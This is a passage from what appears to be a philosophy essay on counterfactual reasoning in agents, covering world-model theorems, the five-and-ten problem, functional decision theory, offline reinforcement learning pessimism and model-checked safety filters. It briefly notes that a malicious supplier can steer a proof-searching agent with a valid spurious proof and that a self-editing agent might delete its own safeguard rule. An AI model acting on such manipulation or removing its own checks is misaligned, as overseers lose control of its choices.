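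The proof finds the transition probabilities by giving the agent goals that amount to bets. Suppose we want to know how likely the lift doors are to open when the robot presses the call button. We give the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- flash its lamp, then press the button on ten separate visits, with the doors opening at most k times
- beep, then press the button on ten separate visits, with the doors opening more than k times

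Once the robot has flashed its lamp or beeped, it can't influence how often the doors open, so this first action shows which result it is betting on. If the doors open with a probability of 0.7 on each visit, then over ten visits they will open more than 6 times with a probability of 0.65 and more than 7 times with a probability of 0.38. A perfect agent will therefore beep for every k up to 6 and flash its lamp from 7 onwards. Dividing 7, where it switches, by the ten visits gives an estimate of 0.7. The estimate is fairly rough, because the agent would switch at the same point for any probability between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 visits, the range narrows to between 0.694 and 0.704.

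In general, if the true transition probability is p, the error is at most √(2p(1 − p)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))). A goal with ten visits has a depth of 21, so for p = 0.7 and δ = 0.1 the bound is about 0.15, and with 100 visits it is about 0.05. Even if the agent is only guaranteed to succeed a tenth as often as the best possible agent, 100 visits give a bound of about 0.15. For nearly perfect agents and deep goals, the error shrinks faster, roughly as δ/√n + 1/n. Richens and colleagues point out that a competent agent can still be badly wrong, in relative terms, about very unlikely outcomes. This makes it similar to the hunters, who did best by ignoring small probabilities.

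Agents whose goals concern only the next step are different. If the robot's only goal is for the doors to open now, it has to know whether pressing the button works better than knocking, but not how well either works. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect performance on all such goals puts no limits on any transition probability, because if every action had the same effects, every choice would be equally good whatever the probabilities were. The agent's choices still show which actions are at least as good as the others, just as the program that predicted half the correct time for every journey still ranked the routes correctly. Deeper goals expose errors like this because the best choice depends on the actual figures.

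They tested a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents learned from recordings of random behaviour lasting between 500 and 10,000 steps. With 10,000 steps, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.066 for goals of depth 10 and 0.031 for goals of depth 600. With 500 steps, these errors were 0.171 and 0.155. Deeper goals presumably helped so little after 500 steps because the agents' predictions were poor. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee applied to none of them, but the method still worked well for agents that did well on average.

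These agents, however, planned with a learned model of the environment. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a model from the behaviour of an agent that already has one. It doesn't test the more surprising claim, supported by the proof, that agents never designed to have a model must learn one if they are competent enough.

### Containing a model without planning

The proof is about the information in an agent's behaviour. If a table listed a good first action for every goal and situation, we could calculate the transition probabilities from it, so in this sense the table contains a world model. A program that looked up its actions in this table would not be comparing consequences in the way McCarthy had in mind. Richens and colleagues accept that their theorem shows neither that an agent uses its model to plan nor what the agent knows.

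The result is still stronger than some older ones. The statistician Leonard Savage showed that if an agent's preferences are consistent enough, we can describe it as acting on a set of beliefs and values, but those beliefs could all be false. In the theorem about goals, the recovered probabilities must be close to the real ones because the premise concerns how often the agent actually succeeds.

How much an agent must have learned depends on what it succeeds at. Suppose a lamp beside a lift is usually lit when there is a queue. To pursue any goal in the building, a robot has to know how its actions are likely to affect the lamp and the queue, but not which one affects the other. If it also has to cope with an engineer who switches the lamp on by hand, it needs to know which affects which. Richens and colleagues conclude from a similar case that adapting to new environments takes strictly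 more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

### Success at tasks that never arise

Someone who believes in modal facts might see these theorems as the missing proof that planning requires such facts. A transition probability concerns what would follow an action, including one the agent never takes. So if successful agents must have learned these probabilities, their success seems to depend on modal facts.

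But the premises are about more than actual success. A robot's record contains only the goals it had and what happened when it pursued them, whereas the theorem about goals assumes competence at every goal up to a certain depth. The proof uses far fewer goals, but still many. The environment in the experiments has 2,000 combinations of a state, an action and a next state. Testing each combination with 100 attempts per goal could take 100 goals, or 200,000 goals in total, and a working robot might face hardly any of them. For the theorem about shifts, the set of tasks is infinite, because q can take any value between 0 and 1. Both theorems also compare the agent with the best possible one, which may never exist. Each theorem therefore rests on a modal premise, that the agent *would* do nearly as well as any agent *could* at tasks that may never arise.

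We can't replace a claim about how an agent would do on any task with a claim about its record on the tasks it actually faces. Suppose a robot has a table listing the right action for every task it will face and a random action for every other task. It will do as well throughout its life as a robot with an accurate model would. But if we tried to recover transition probabilities from its table, we would get nonsense. For instance, the table might imply that a door opens more than eight times out of ten and also that it opens at most three times out of ten.

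Nobody is likely to build such a robot, on purpose or by accident. A long and varied record of success is therefore good evidence that an agent would succeed at other tasks, and so that its behaviour encodes a model. But we need induction to get from the record to the theorem's premise.

The theorems thus connect one modal claim with another, much as Cartwright's slogan would lead us to expect. They assume something about how the agent would perform, and from this they derive conclusions about what would follow from each action. They still aren't trivial, since few people would have guessed that the ability to reach goals determines the transition probabilities, and the result about agents that care only about the next step shows that not every kind of competence does. But we can't use the theorems to infer modal facts from actual success, because anyone who doubts that there are modal facts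 can doubt the premise for the same reason.

### How a regularity theorist can describe competence

People who think regularities are enough can accept the theorems. They can first point out that an engineer could actually run the necessary queries on the robot's program by entering each goal and recording only the first action it selected, without any lift having to move. Richens and colleagues recovered their models this way, from outputs their simulated agents actually produced, so the calculation uses only a pattern in actual events.

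The engineer can rely on the result only if the robot's bets are good. To check this, she could let it carry out a random sample of the goals and compare its success rate with that of other robots. If it did well, she would conclude that it would also do well at the goals outside the sample. A believer in modal facts will say that this conclusion goes beyond anything that happened. The regularity theorist can agree, and explain the conclusion in the same way as the prediction about the parcel and the stair rail. How the program would respond to another goal depends on its code and on laws that summarise how actual circuits behave, and what the lift would do depends on similar laws. On this view, claims about competence are modal, but the pattern of actual events makes them true.

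The robot with the lucky table helps the regularity theorist. It has the same lifetime record as the robot with a model, but the two store different things in memory, as anyone could find by inspecting them. Their difference in competence therefore depends on an actual difference between them, and gives us no reason to believe in modal facts that could vary while everything that happens stays the same.

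A harder case for the regularity theorist is one in which the agents are identical and the environments differ only in what would have happened. The two worlds with the counter were like this, since they differed only in what a 1 sent in state 0 would have done. Suppose we give the planner the goal of getting the counter from 0 to 4 in one step. In A no agent could do this, so the planner's failure doesn't count against it. In B a single 1 would have done it, but the planner, which believes the rule that is correct in A, would fail. By the definition that Richens and colleagues use, the same planner with the same history would be competent at this goal in A and incompetent in B. (The theorem itself doesn't apply to this counter, which can't return to an earlier state.)

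If both worlds are possible, an agent's competence depends on more than everything that ever happens to it and around it. Humeans deny that world B is possible. Neither theorem helps settle this, because each takes the environment's probabilities as given and does not address what determines them.

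## Options the agent could prove it will not take

A planner normally treats its options as open because it has not yet worked out which one it will choose. A deterministic program that can read its own code may be able to work this out in advance. Once it has proved that it will take the ramp, taking the lift is no longer even an epistemic possibility for it. This is hard for both sides of the dispute, because believers in modal facts need a fact about what would follow from an output that, as a matter of mathematics, the program doesn't give, and people who rely on regularities need a pattern that covers such an output.

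### Choice in a deterministic world

Determinism causes trouble even for agents that can't predict themselves. Suppose the laws of nature and the initial state of the universe together imply that the robot takes the ramp. Gallow, in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, discusses four plausible claims that can't all be true:

1. If the robot had taken the lift, no law of nature would have been broken.
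2. If the robot had taken the lift, the universe would still have started in the same state.
3. If the robot had taken the lift, something would have been different.
4. If two things would have been the case, so would anything that necessarily follows from them together.

The first two claims imply that the laws and the initial state would have been the same. Everything that actually happened follows from these, so by the fourth claim it would all still have happened, including the ramp journey, which contradicts the third claim.

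Lewis rejects the first claim. As with Nixon's button, he thinks a small miracle, a violation of our laws, would have sent the robot towards the lift. Cian Dorr rejects the second claim and says that the past would have been very slightly different, all the way back to the beginning. Who is right hardly matters for a delivery robot, because on both accounts the lift has the same motor and passengers, so the parcel arrives at the same time.

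It does matter for some bets, which Gallow adapts from Arif Ahmed. Suppose you are certain that the laws are deterministic and that nothing ever breaks them, and you have to choose one of these bets:

| | No law is ever broken | A law is broken |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | $10 | $0 |
| Bet B | $1 | $11 |

Suppose you are certain that a particular set of laws holds. Bet A pays $10 if it holds and nothing if it doesn't. Bet B pays $1 if it holds and $11 if it doesn't. You should surely take bet A. But on Lewis's account, whichever bet you take, a law would have been broken if you had taken the other. If you take bet A, you win $10 but would have won $11 with bet B. If you take bet B, you win $1 and would have won nothing with bet A. Causal decision theory tells you to choose the act that would have the best results, so it recommends bet B, even though you are certain that it will pay only $1.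 A similar bet on the initial state of the universe causes the same problem for Dorr's account. Some philosophers reply that these aren't genuine decisions, or that we shouldn't trust our intuitions about such far-fetched cases.

Gallow rejects the fourth claim instead. He evaluates counterfactuals with structural equations, changing the choice and recalculating only what depends on it, as McCarthy and Hayes do when they cut a signal line. Your choice of bet doesn't affect whether anything breaks a law, so if you had taken bet B, no law would have been broken and you would have won $1. In a second model, the same method shows that the initial state would have been unchanged.

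We can't merge the two models, because Gallow requires every combination of values in a model to be possible, and bet B, unbroken laws and the actual initial state are not possible together. His theory therefore never implies that all three would have held, but it also doesn't imply that either a law would have been broken or the past would have been different. Gallow is unsure what you should do if you have to bet on the laws and the past together.

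He argues that we can control whether a combination holds without controlling either part of it. Suppose you could flip a coin but don't. You can't control whether it fails to land heads or whether it fails to land tails, since no choice you could make would guarantee heads or guarantee tails. But you can make sure it lands neither heads nor tails by leaving it in your pocket.

The lack of an answer here matters little for a theory of ordinary planning, since the value of a route through an office building doesn't depend on the whole history of the universe. But the theory still uses modal notions, because Gallow counts a set of equations as correct if they continue to hold in possible worlds that are not too different from ours. He shows that useful counterfactuals can be true in a deterministic world, but this leaves open whether the pattern of events makes them true.

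### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that reasons about its own program faces a worse difficulty. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe an agent that can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and wants as much money as possible. The world is a program that pays out whatever the agent takes. The agent knows both programs, and it searches for a proof of a statement of this form:

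*If I take the five, I get x, and if I take the ten, I get y.*

If the agent finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. Given enough time to search, the agent takes the five, even though the design looks sensible. Let P be the statement "if I take the five, I get 5, and if I take the ten, I get 0".

1. Suppose there is a proof of P. The agent will find it and take the five, because 5 is more than 0.
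2. It then gets 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The second half is also true in ordinary logic, because the agent doesn't take the ten and so its antecedent is false.
4. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent can go through steps 1 to 3 itself, which means that it can prove this conditional.
5. Löb's theorem says that if a system can prove "if P is provable, then P", it can prove P. In symbols, □(□P → P) → □P, where □ means "it is provable that". So there is a proof of P, and the agent finds it and takes the five.

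The proof is valid, and P is true. The agent takes the five because it can prove that the ten would be worthless, and it can prove this only because it takes the five. More thinking won't help, because the agent's reasoning contains no mistake to find.

Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, points out that the argument assumes the agent knows enough about the order of its search to be sure that it would find the bad proof before a better one. An agent that tries short proofs first will take the ten in this simple world. But if we replace the world's program with a more complicated one that pays the same amounts, the shortest proof may be spurious. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, which credits Benja Fallenstein with noticing the problem, describes an agent that receives its proofs from someone else. A malicious supplier can make this agent choose badly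 by giving it a valid proof.

Demski and Garrabrant use the example to show that we don't fully understand how agents work out the consequences of their actions, even when everything is known and the choice is trivial. They don't expect future machines to get stuck this way. When asked why they didn't take the five, people may think something absurd, such as "I'd have to be blind", but they still take the ten.

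In this example, "if I take the ten, I get 0" and "if I take the ten, I get 10" are both true in the logician's sense, because the agent doesn't take the ten, but only the second helps it choose. An agent can therefore believe only truths about what happens and still choose badly, which might seem to show that a planner needs modal facts. A regularity theorist can reply that the second statement follows from a general rule that any agent gets the amount it takes, while the first follows only from a fact about this agent's choice. We saw the same contrast between laws and the coincidence that all the coins behind a sofa are silver. The reply explains which conditional the agent should use, but not how to build an agent that finds it.

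### Attempts at repair

Vladimir Nesov proposed that, before considering any payoffs, the agent should look for a proof that it won't take some option. If it finds one, it should take that option immediately. Taking the option would make the proof's conclusion false, so if the agent's logic proves only truths, no such proof exists. The agent therefore can't prove that the ten is worthless by first proving that it won't take it. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* gives an early version of the rule and a proof that it works for an idealised agent that can always find out whether a statement is provable.

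Benson-Tilsen shows that something like this rule, known as "playing chicken with the universe", is unavoidable for one class of simple agents. For each action, these agents go through the possible payoffs in a set order and accept the first one they can prove. An agent that can prove it won't take an action can prove any payoff for it, so it accepts whichever comes first. If the highest possible payoff always comes first, such an action looks at least as good as any other, which has the same effect as Nesov's rule. Benson-Tilsen proves that no other order guarantees the best choice whatever the payoffs are.

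The rule works by preventing the agent from knowing what it will do, which is an odd drawback. Benson-Tilsen adds that an agent able to edit its own code might delete the rule. The rule also doesn't protect an agent's judgements about other agents. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a program that always chooses Low, even though High would yield 3, Medium 2 and Low 1. We can prove that the program never chooses Medium, and therefore that if it chooses Medium, it gets 3. A proof-searching procedure that considers Medium before High will report that Medium is the program's best option.

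Another approach is to change the agent's logic. In standard logics of knowledge, whatever an agent knows is true. According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), such logics become inconsistent when the agent can form sentences about its own knowledge, because Löb's theorem then lets it prove anything. The paper offers two logics that avoid this. But an agent that learned in some other way that it was going to take the five would still conclude that "if I take the ten, I get nothing" is true, so it would also need a better kind of conditional.

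The agent could instead assign probabilities to mathematical claims it hasn't proved, including claims about its own output. To evaluate taking the ten, it would divide the probability that it takes the ten and gets nothing by the probability that it takes the ten. If it is certain that it will take the five, this is zero divided by zero. If it is slightly uncertain, the result is defined but still not sensible. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, an agent that always turns left thinks it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It therefore expects turning right to go badly, so it keeps turning left.

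*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes the same problem in a system that uses a simulated betting market to assign probabilities to mathematical claims. A trader can bet that taking the ten would have a low payoff and lose nothing as long as the agent takes the five, because nothing settles the bet.

The obvious remedy is to make the agent take each option occasionally, at moments it can't predict. It will then sometimes take the ten, get ten dollars and learn from the result. Planners with a misleading log also needed this kind of regularity in actual trials. But random trials show only what happens when the agent acts unpredictably. Demski and Garrabrant consider an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its source code. The interviewer may forgive a rare random theft, but will never hire an agent whose code makes it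 steal whenever it can. Random thefts are therefore a poor guide to what would happen if the agent's code made it steal whenever it could.

*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* proposes that the agent consider altered copies of itself, each of which simply takes one option at this decision. The copy that takes the ten gets ten dollars, and the proof of this doesn't depend on what the original does. This seems to me the most natural repair for the five-and-ten problem, and it is close to an intervention. But it has trouble with the security guard case, because the interviewer has read the original's code, not the copy's.

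### Functional decision theory

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) developed a theory for cases in which something else in the world depends on the agent's program. Their main example is Newcomb's problem. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has studied you. You can take only a closed box, or both that box and an open box containing $1,000. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

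Causal decision theory treats the closed box's contents as fixed. If p is your probability that the box is full, you expect $1,000,000p from taking it alone and $1,000 more from taking both, so by this theory you should take both. Functional decision theory compares what would follow if your decision procedure gave each output. If the procedure outputs "one box", the predictor probably foresaw this, and the expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If it outputs "both", the expected payoff is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

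The formulas are very similar. Each theory recommends the action *a* that maximises an expected value:

- Causal decision theory: E(V | do(ACT = *a*), OBS = *x*)
- Functional decision theory: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, *x*) = *a*))

Here V is how much the agent values the outcome, *x* is what it has observed, P is its probabilities and G is a graph of what depends on what. The first formula intervenes on a physical act, and the second on the output of a mathematical function. When that output changes, every copy or accurate model of the agent changes with it.

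If a function gives a certain output for a certain input, it does so necessarily. Supposing that it gives a different output is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Functional decision theory therefore seems to need counterpossibles, which are counterfactuals with impossible antecedents. Possible worlds don't help, because the antecedent isn't true in any of them. Lewis's account leads to another form of the five-and-ten problem, because it makes every counterpossible trivially true. "If my program output 'one box', I would get nothing" is then as true as "if my program output 'one box', I would get a million".

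Yudkowsky and Soares say the main drawback of their theory, compared with causal decision theory, is the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossibles. They think the difficulty is technical, since mathematicians reason comfortably about what follows if an unproved conjecture is false. But those mathematicians don't know that the conjecture is true, whereas an agent may know exactly what its program outputs. Soares and Fallenstein give a better example: if P = NP (roughly, if every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve), then much of the encryption on the internet would fail. That conditional still seems informative even if someone proves that P is not equal to NP.

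Supporters of the theory don't have to believe in impossible worlds. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent's hypotheticals to notes on scratch paper, which are useful for choosing but don't describe another reality. On this deflationary view, the agent still needs a method for constructing the right hypotheticals. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) notes that the theory needs only the effects of interventions, the second layer of Pearl's hierarchy. But these are interventions on logical variables, and nobody has a formal theory of how one logical fact influences another. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) asks which laws of logic would fail if a program gave an output it doesn't give, and concludes that the question may not be meaningful.

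### Two ways to avoid impossible worlds

Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, favours causal decision theory but thinks the problem is less serious than it looks. The first of two replies is that "the agent's algorithm" can be read in two ways. If the phrase always names the function that the agent actually uses, a different output is impossible. But it can also mean whichever algorithm the agent uses, just as "the prime minister" can mean whoever holds the job. The agent could have used a different algorithm, so on this reading it is possible for "the agent's algorithm" to recommend one box. Kocurek thinks this second reading gives the answers that supporters of functional decision theory want in Newcomb's problem and other standard cases, and that it suits most people, since they don't know what algorithm they use.

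Yudkowsky and Soares had already considered a version of this idea. They objected that imagining a different function isn't enough, because the predictor predicts the output of the agent's actual function. We also have to imagine the predictor responding as if the actual function had behaved differently, which is again a counterpossible.

This objection isn't convincing if the predictor examined the agent. If the agent had already had a different algorithm at that point, the predictor would have found that algorithm and predicted its output, and nothing in this story is impossible. The objection is stronger when the two systems have no such connection. Suppose two companies independently write the same program for their robots. If one company had written a different program, the other company's robot would have behaved the same. Yudkowsky and Soares want a robot to treat its choice as linked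 to the other robot's in such cases, just as the answers of two calculators are linked however far apart they are. Kocurek's first reply doesn't provide that link.

Kocurek also accepts that the reply fails for an agent that is certain it would have the same algorithm whatever the output. Few people have this certainty, but an artificial agent that can read its source code might.

Kocurek suggests that, for these agents, the supposition changes how we interpret words. For example, if "planet" still covered Pluto, there would be nine planets, even though the solar system would be no different. Similarly, an agent that supposes its program outputs "lift" can let the program's name stand for a different function that does output "lift", and work out what follows. Kocurek and Ethan Jerzak have shown that, for a simple formal language, this approach yields the same logic as one with impossible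 worlds.

It also helps with an objection from Wolfgang Schwarz. If an agent supposes that A and not-A are both true, it seems to give each a probability of 1, although the probability of not-A should be 1 minus the probability of A. Kocurek answers that "not" in the agent's supposition needn't mean what it means in our theory of probability. The agent's probabilities can obey all the usual rules if we state those rules with our own "not".

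This shows that counterpossible reasoning doesn't require impossible worlds, but it leaves open which reinterpretation the agent should use. One function matches the robot's program except that it outputs "lift" this morning. Another also outputs "lift" this morning, but drives the robot down the stairs every afternoon. Kocurek says that only some reinterpretations are reasonable and that context settles which, but concedes that "in a sense, the problem of counterpossible lingers". Goodman had the same problem when he tried to say which facts to keep in the match example.

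### Judging counterfactuals by their results

Kocurek mentions that artificial agents might learn from experience which ways of handling counterpossibles bring the most utility in typical situations. This idea is attractive because, if an agent expects the building to explode whenever it considers the lift, the obvious complaint is that agents who think like this do badly.

But the complaint is circular. When we say that an agent does badly because of its counterfactuals, we are comparing its results with those it would have had with better ones, and that comparison is itself counterfactual. An agent that already has a view about which alternatives to take seriously will use it to judge other agents, and will usually conclude that those who share it choose best.

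One defence of accepting the circle is that the alternatives are no better. A justification that isn't circular must either stop at something it doesn't justify or go on forever. We also have to start reasoning with some idea of what is possible, and we can revise it later. Relativity, for example, led physicists to give up some assumptions about space and time that Kant thought were fixed before all experience. Gallow similarly doesn't think it would be vicious to explain counterfactuals by causal influence and causal influence by counterfactuals. He still prefers a theory that avoids this narrower circle, because such a theory can explain more.

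I think the circularity is acceptable only if evidence can still change the agent's beliefs. The agent that takes the five believes it would have got nothing from the ten, so it judges that it chose well, and it could go on judging this forever. Actually trying the ten, or seeing another agent try it, would correct the mistake. If a thousand agents with different ways of reasoning face the two bills, those that take the ten will end up with more money, and we can observe this without any counterfactuals.

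We can conclude that our agent should copy the other agents only if we assume that what happened to them is a guide to what would happen to it. Regularity theorists and believers in modal facts both make this assumption whenever they learn from a log. The assumption is much less secure when something in the world has read our agent's code, because the other agents have different code and may get different results for that reason.

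## What follows for the design of agents

Few people or machines in an office building have access to the delivery robot's code, so its builders can usually treat other robots' results as a guide to its own. They still have to decide how its program should handle suppositions and untried options, and how to test it. Few of these decisions depend on whether there are modal facts.

### Four ways to suppose that something didn't happen

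Suppose a juror is hearing a murder case. A journalist giving evidence blurts out that the defendant took part in a gang brawl, and the judge tells the jury to reason as if he hadn't. The juror has also seen that the defendant has the gang's tattoo. She could follow the judge's instruction in at least four ways:

- The causal rule cuts the brawl off from its causes, sets "he took part" to false and keeps everything she has observed.
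- The evidential rule also keeps everything she has observed, but cuts nothing. She treats "he didn't take part" as a piece of news and revises her beliefs about its causes as well as its effects.
- The closest-world rule lets her change her observations too, and looks for the smallest changes that leave a believable story.
- The closest-model rule replaces her view of the case with that of a similar person who knows less about it.

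Some invented figures show how much the choice matters. Suppose the rest of the evidence makes the defendant 95% likely to be guilty. If he is innocent, there is a 2% chance that someone is framing him, and anyone framing him would get the journalist and the judge to speak as they did. If nobody is framing him and he wasn't in the brawl, the chance that they would speak as they did is 1 in 1,000. Half the young men in town belong to the gang, and all its members have the tattoo and took part in the brawl. Among the other young men, 1 in 1,000 has the tattoo, or 1 in 10 if someone is framing them. The juror votes to convict if she is more than 90% sure that the defendant is guilty, and reports the judge if she is more than 90% sure that someone is framing him.

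| Rule | Probability of guilt | Probability of a frame-up | What the juror does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 45% | 52% | Votes to acquit |
| Evidential | 1% | 99% | Votes to acquit and reports the judge |
| Closest world | 95% | Under 1% | Votes to convict |
| Closest model | 95% | Under 1% | Votes to convict |

Under both the causal and evidential rules, the juror must explain why two people spoke of something that didn't happen. A frame-up explains it well, and it implies that the defendant is innocent. Under the evidential rule, she also infers that he isn't in the gang, since every member took part, so she must explain the tattoo too. The probability of guilt together with both coincidences is 0.95 × 0.001 × 0.001, or about one in a million, while that of a frame-up is 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.1, or one in ten thousand. The judge surely didn't want the jury to conclude that she was part of a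 conspiracy.

The causal rule's result also depends on the direction of causation. If the brawl was the gang's initiation ceremony, taking part made someone a member. Setting the brawl to false then makes the defendant a non-member, and the causal rule gives the same figures as the evidential one. Pearl's three-step procedure avoids the frame-up because it treats the two statements as effects of the brawl and recalculates them.

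The last two rules can lead to different verdicts if the juror is an old friend of the defendant and watched him plan the brawl. Suppose that if the juror set aside every memory connected with the brawl, his other memories of the defendant would lower the probability of guilt to 70%. Under the closest-world rule, he should acquit. Under the closest-model rule, he should reason like a juror who has never met the defendant, so he should convict.

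A planner choosing a route has an easier task than a juror because it evaluates each option before seeing any of the effects. The causal rule therefore works well for the planner, whereas the evidential rule goes wrong when the log is confounded. A program that investigates an accident has already seen the effects, so it needs something closer to Pearl's procedure.

The judge wanted a fair verdict and may not have cared what would have happened without the brawl, even if, as a believer in modal facts might say, only one rule can be right about that. Designers likewise have to start from what they want the supposition for, which they can't learn from any theory of modality.

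### Goals that mention what would have happened

The metaphysics matters more if an agent's goal is counterfactual. Tsirtsis and colleagues describe a measure of harm that Richens and others proposed in 2022. It uses a structural causal model to estimate how well off someone would have been under a default action, given what actually happened. If they would have been better off, the difference counts as harm; otherwise the harm is zero.

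An agent that had to avoid harm would face the same problem as the doctor who thought harming a patient was worse than failing to cure one. If no treatment is the default and a recovery counts as 1, the expected harm per patient is zero in the model where the drug does nothing and 0.5 in the model where it cures half the patients and harms the rest.

An agent that optimizes only average results doesn't have this problem. Tsirtsis and colleagues set out an identity that some training methods use: averaging the counterfactual predictions for all the cases in a log gives the effect of the intervention. Both drug models imply that half the patients would have recovered without the drug, although they disagree about which half. These disagreements don't cancel out in the harm measure, because it counts losses and ignores gains.

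A designer who adds a penalty for harm may have to choose a model that no trial can check. That choice is a guess that could be wrong if there are facts about what would have happened to each patient under a different treatment. Otherwise, it is closer to a policy about whom to protect, and the designer should justify it as a policy.

### Options that nobody has tested

Suppose the robot's program scores routes from 0 to 1. The ramp's true score is 0.6, and the program estimates 0.61 from a long record of journeys. A service tunnel's true score is only 0.3, but no robot has used it, and the program estimates 0.8. If the program picks the route with the highest estimate, the robot takes the tunnel and gets 0.3. If the program first subtracts 0.4 from the tunnel's estimate because it has no data on tunnels, that estimate drops to 0.4 and the robot takes the ramp.

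This kind of mistake is common even when estimates are right on average. Suppose ten untested routes are each worth 0.3, and the program's errors are independent and spread evenly between −0.5 and +0.5. Each route has a 19% chance of being rated above 0.61. The chance that at least one is rated above the ramp is 1 − 0.81¹⁰, or about 88%. The more untested options a planner searches, the more likely it is to find one that it badly overrates.

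The problem is most serious in offline reinforcement learning, which trains an agent on a fixed set of recordings without letting it act. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that an action missing from the recordings may get a high value just because of how the program set its initial values, and no experience ever corrects it. The usual remedy is pessimism. In the version that *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, the program calculates the value of action *a* in state *s* as

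estimated reward + estimated value of what follows − Γ(*s*, *a*),

where the penalty Γ is large if the recordings contain few examples of that action in that state. The value of what follows already includes the penalties for later steps, so a plan that goes through several unfamiliar situations pays several times.

The penalty helps only because it is uneven, since subtracting 0.4 from both routes would leave the tunnel ahead. *Generalization in offline RL* (2026) argues more generally that the structure of pessimism matters more than the amount. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that adding a pessimistic strategy improved other offline methods on standard tests. Many methods have no visible penalty and consider only actions that appear in the recordings. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*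 (2025) points out that this is pessimism too, since it amounts to assuming the worst about all other actions.

If the tunnel is really worth 0.9, the same pessimistic penalty keeps the robot on the ramp, where it gets 0.3 less every day than it would in the tunnel. A robot that can experiment should usually add a bonus to uncertain estimates instead, so that it tries the tunnel and learns its value. If one trial is enough to reveal that value, the robot loses 0.3 once if the tunnel is bad and gains 0.3 a day if it is good. Over 100 days, the trial is worthwhile if there is more than about a 1% chance that the tunnel is worth 0.9. This reasoning assumes that a bad trial only makes a parcel late, so it doesn't justify trials that could damage a parcel, such as pushing it over the stair rail.

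None of this depends on what makes it true that the tunnel is worth 0.3. A Humean and a believer in powers would both want to include the penalty, because it reflects how little the program knows about the tunnel.

### What "impossible" means in a verified plan

Designers often want a proof that the most dangerous mistakes can't happen. A model checker is a program that looks for such proofs by working through a model of the system. Suppose the model has four states: the robot is in the corridor, on the landing, at the edge of the top step, or at the bottom of the stairs after a fall. The robot's program may move it back and forth between the corridor and the landing, or from the landing to the edge to let people pass. At the edge, it always reverses.

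The model checker starts with the corridor and repeatedly adds every state the robot can reach in one more step. It adds the landing, then the edge, and then finds no new states. No step leads out of this set, so the robot never falls in a run of any length. Here, "a fall is impossible" means that "the robot falls" is false in every run of the model. The runs correspond to possible worlds in philosophers' accounts of necessity, but they include only what the programmer put in the model.

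Now suppose the floor is sometimes wet, and a robot reversing at the edge can slip and fall. The original model has no transition for this. The proof is still mathematically correct, but real robots can fall. Once we add the missing transition, the model checker finds a run from the corridor to the landing, to the edge and down the stairs.

A safety filter, which blocks dangerous actions while the robot is working, fails for the same reason. One common design works backwards from the fall, marking a state as unsafe if every action there might lead to a fall or to another unsafe state. It then blocks any action that might lead to an unsafe state. The original model leaves out the slip, so the filter treats the edge as safe because the robot can reverse, and it only stops the robot from driving forward once it is there. With the slip included, both actions at the edge might end in a fall, so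 the filter marks the edge as unsafe and stops the robot one step earlier, before it leaves the landing.

Records of past journeys can't rule out missing transitions. If reversing at the edge causes a slip 0.3% of the time, there is still about a 5% chance of seeing no slips in 1,000 attempts, and the next 1,000 would cause about three falls. Designers can guard against this by adding every transition they can't rule out. But if the robot might slip anywhere, the filter may not let it move at all, so this caution has the same kind of drawback as pessimism about untested routes.

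If the model omits the slip and, by luck, no robot ever falls, a believer in governing laws can still say the guarantee was wrong, because the laws allowed a fall. A Humean can agree, since a good summary of how wheels behave on wet floors may also allow a slip that never happens. They disagree about what makes the guarantee wrong, but both would tell the engineer to check the floor.

### Tests that separate the three kinds of question

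A single score for "causal reasoning" can hide whether an agent is weak at prediction, interventions or counterfactuals, and tests of counterfactuals are especially easy to design badly. *Executable Counterfactuals* (Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues, 2025) points out that many of these tests supply all the relevant facts. The model then has no background conditions to infer, so the question tests reasoning about an intervention instead.

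Their own test uses short computer programs with a hidden number. In one of them, the hidden number *r* is a whole number from 2 to 8. When the input *x* is above 15, the program returns *x* + *r* if *r* is below 5 and *r* × *x* otherwise. When *x* is 15 or less, it returns *r* − *x*. The model is told that an input of 16 gave 20 and asked what an input of 10 would have given. It has to work out that *r* was 4, change the input and calculate −6. In the interventional version, the model is told *r*.

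Strong models such as OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet were 25 to 40% less accurate on the counterfactual versions. Some questions have more than one right answer because several hidden numbers fit the observation. The table shows how often three models gave the complete set of right answers.

| Model | Simple branches | Longer branches | Several hidden numbers | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
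| o4-mini | 76.2% | 90.2% | 42.3% | 74.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60.6% | 59.0% | 58.8% | 46.9% |
| GPT-4o | 25.6% | 32.9% | 41.7% | 4.4% |

Models often failed at abduction. Some assumed a convenient value for the hidden number, and others lost track while working through unnecessary cases. Training a small model to imitate a stronger model's reasoning helped with programs like those in training but not with programs with loops, while reinforcement learning helped with both. These models are more than a year old, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones, but the paired design is still the best way to isolate abduction. It also avoids disputes about modal facts, because the code determines what the other input would have produced.

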